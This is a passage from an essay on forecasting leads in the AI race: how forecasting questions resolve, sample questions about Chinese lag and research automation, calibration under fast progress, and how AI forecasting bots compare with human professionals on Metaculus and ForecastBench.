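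Resolution rules matter as much as the number of questions. In the survey that had 421 people predict AI progress in 2025, one question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category, so the question had no answer. The survey also gave forecasters a revenue figure for OpenAI that was already months old. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, Gemini 3 Pro set the final score on five of the seven tasks, but Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. Each of these flaws would be worse for a question about leads, because a lead may be only a few months long.

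Here are three model questions:

1. Between January 1 and March 31, 2027, will the best Chinese model be more than 7.3 months behind on average? On each day, the lag is the time since the release of the latest American record holder that the Chinese model matches to within one point on Epoch AI's index. The scores are those published by April 30, 2027.
2. One developer will have the highest score on the same index on January 1, 2027. Will any rival be at least three points ahead of it on any day before February 1?
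3. Suppose that, before 2029, an independent evaluator confirms that AI systems do more than half of one developer's research work, completing tasks from high-level prompts while people supervise. Will that developer's lead over its closest rival, counting unreleased models, be at least one month longer six months later?

The threshold in the question about Chinese models is based on the average lag in the first eight months of 2026. A platform could repeat the question every quarter for other pairs of rivals and for separate skills, such as software engineering. The persistence forecast is that the answer will be the same as in the previous quarter. Scorers can turn that forecast into a probability by counting how often it was right in the past.

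The three-point margin in the question about first place filters out noise, but only two of the 11 changes since March 2023 had a margin that large on the day they happened. The baseline would therefore be a chance of roughly 5% a month. Events that rare provide little evidence about calibration, so a platform should also ask the question without a margin. That would give more events, though some would be due to measurement error.

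The question about automated research measures the lead by how long ago the leader first had a model as good as its rival's current best. This differs slightly from the clock-time lead, which nobody can observe at the time. The evaluator would test both developers' best internal models on unpublished tasks, at the start and after six months, and would need dated copies of the leader's earlier models. To protect the developers' secrets, it could publish only the answer. Without such access, a forecasting platform could settle the question provisionally from released models, then settle it again once developers disclose when their models finished training.

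A conditional question is void if its condition is never met, and this one could produce at most one result per developer. Lower thresholds would help. Anthropic's models worked at this level in 26% of its research and development in August 2026, so a platform could ask the same question at 30%, 40% and 50% for each large developer that agrees to the measurement. Four developers and three thresholds would give 12 results, although they would be strongly correlated.

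A yes to the question about automated research would also not prove that automation had widened the lead. The first developer to automate might also have the most chips, which would have widened its lead anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the general problem with an election. If a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues, the opposition's victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. The remedy is to ask forecasters for the chance of a wider lead with and without automation, both for developers with many chips and for those with few.

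### What would break the calibration

Forecasters who are well calibrated may not stay that way if the race changes. Suppose a forecaster has learned to give the leader an 80% chance each month of keeping first place, and full automation then locks the leader in. The forecasts are now too low, but this won't be clear from the record for some time. If the monthly chance were still 80%, the leader would have an 11% chance of keeping first place for ten months in a row, and that chance would fall below 5% only at 14 months. Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months, so most of it could pass before the evidence was clear.

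Forecasters have already underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI did win gold by then. Across the Olympiad question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts gave 24.6%. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

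These misses may be a single error counted many times, because faster progress raises every AI score together. If so, forecasters had one piece of bad luck and should not change their methods much. Alternatively, AI may be a field in which starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly does worse than reasoning from a strong theory, such as the link between computing power and capability. If so, forecasters should also give history less weight when forecasting leads, although the theories that correctly predicted the pace of AI did not predict that open models would keep up.

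Skill on short-run questions also doesn't show whom to trust on long-run ones. In the tournament, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to find the most accurate forecasters on AI and see what else they believe. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over eight years is more informative than accuracy over three. Short-run questions are therefore more useful for choosing between models, whose short and long forecasts follow from the same assumptions, than for choosing between people.

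Forecasts can also alter the race. A government that reads of a 60% chance of a permanent foreign lead may restrict chip exports, steal the leader's model or start a larger programme. If the lead then ends, nobody can say whether 60% was wrong. A small company reading the same forecast may give up, as followers do in some models of patent races, and so make the forecast come true. Keeping forecasts secret until they resolve would avoid both effects, but nobody could use them in time. It would be better to forecast separately for each likely response, though that again spreads a few results over more questions.

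Only a developer knows how good its unreleased models are and when it will release them, and the people who know most have reasons not to share that information. Its employees could profit by betting on a question about first place, and their bets would make the market more accurate. But a developer could also choose its release date to affect how a question resolves, or change what it measures. So the evaluator in the question about automated research would need fixed testing dates and a contract that the developer could not end if the results became embarrassing.

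### Whether AI forecasters help

AI systems are now good enough at forecasting to take on much of this work. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In summer 2026, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

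| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places in a combined ranking. The teams' statistical tie doesn't prove they were equally skilled. In the spring comparison, Metaculus put the 95% interval for the bots' score on 99 shared questions between −4.87 and 2.37, so either team could have been better. Even in a well-funded contest, about 100 questions were too few to tell which of two strong teams was better.

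Other contests gave similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects that the human scores date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts.

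Good Judgment's other objection matters more for AI races. On questions taken from prediction markets, GPT-4.5 could see the market price, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. No liquid market sets a price for the gap between two companies' unreleased models, so an AI system forecasting that gap would have no price to copy, and the tests are little evidence of how well it would do.

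AI systems are also weak on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says AI agents are fast enough to base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit base rates, but are sometimes overconfident.

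AI forecasters would be useful to a programme on AI leads mainly because they can answer thousands of questions, including every combination of automation, chips and policy that a causal forecast needs, and can repeat the exercise whenever a new model comes out. Developers can also give a bot only the information available at some past date and ask it to forecast what happened next, which is impossible with people. A bot limited to what anyone knew in January 2024 could forecast every month's leader up to November 2026.

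A thousand such bots would produce a thousand forecasts for each month, but the number of lead changes would stay the same, and the shortage is of resolved events like these. Averaging many bots does not fix this shortage. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

Simulated worlds could supply more events. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can replay a game from a saved position, change one thing, and compare the results. Replaying hundreds of technology races this way could show whether a forecaster answers causal and conditional questions correctly. The frequencies would still describe the game, in which programmers chose how quickly technology spreads.

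Many bots are also built to expect persistence. Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, and probably for forecasting who will lead next month. But in a year when AI research became fully automated, it would push every bot that followed it towards the same mistake of giving the status quo too much weight.
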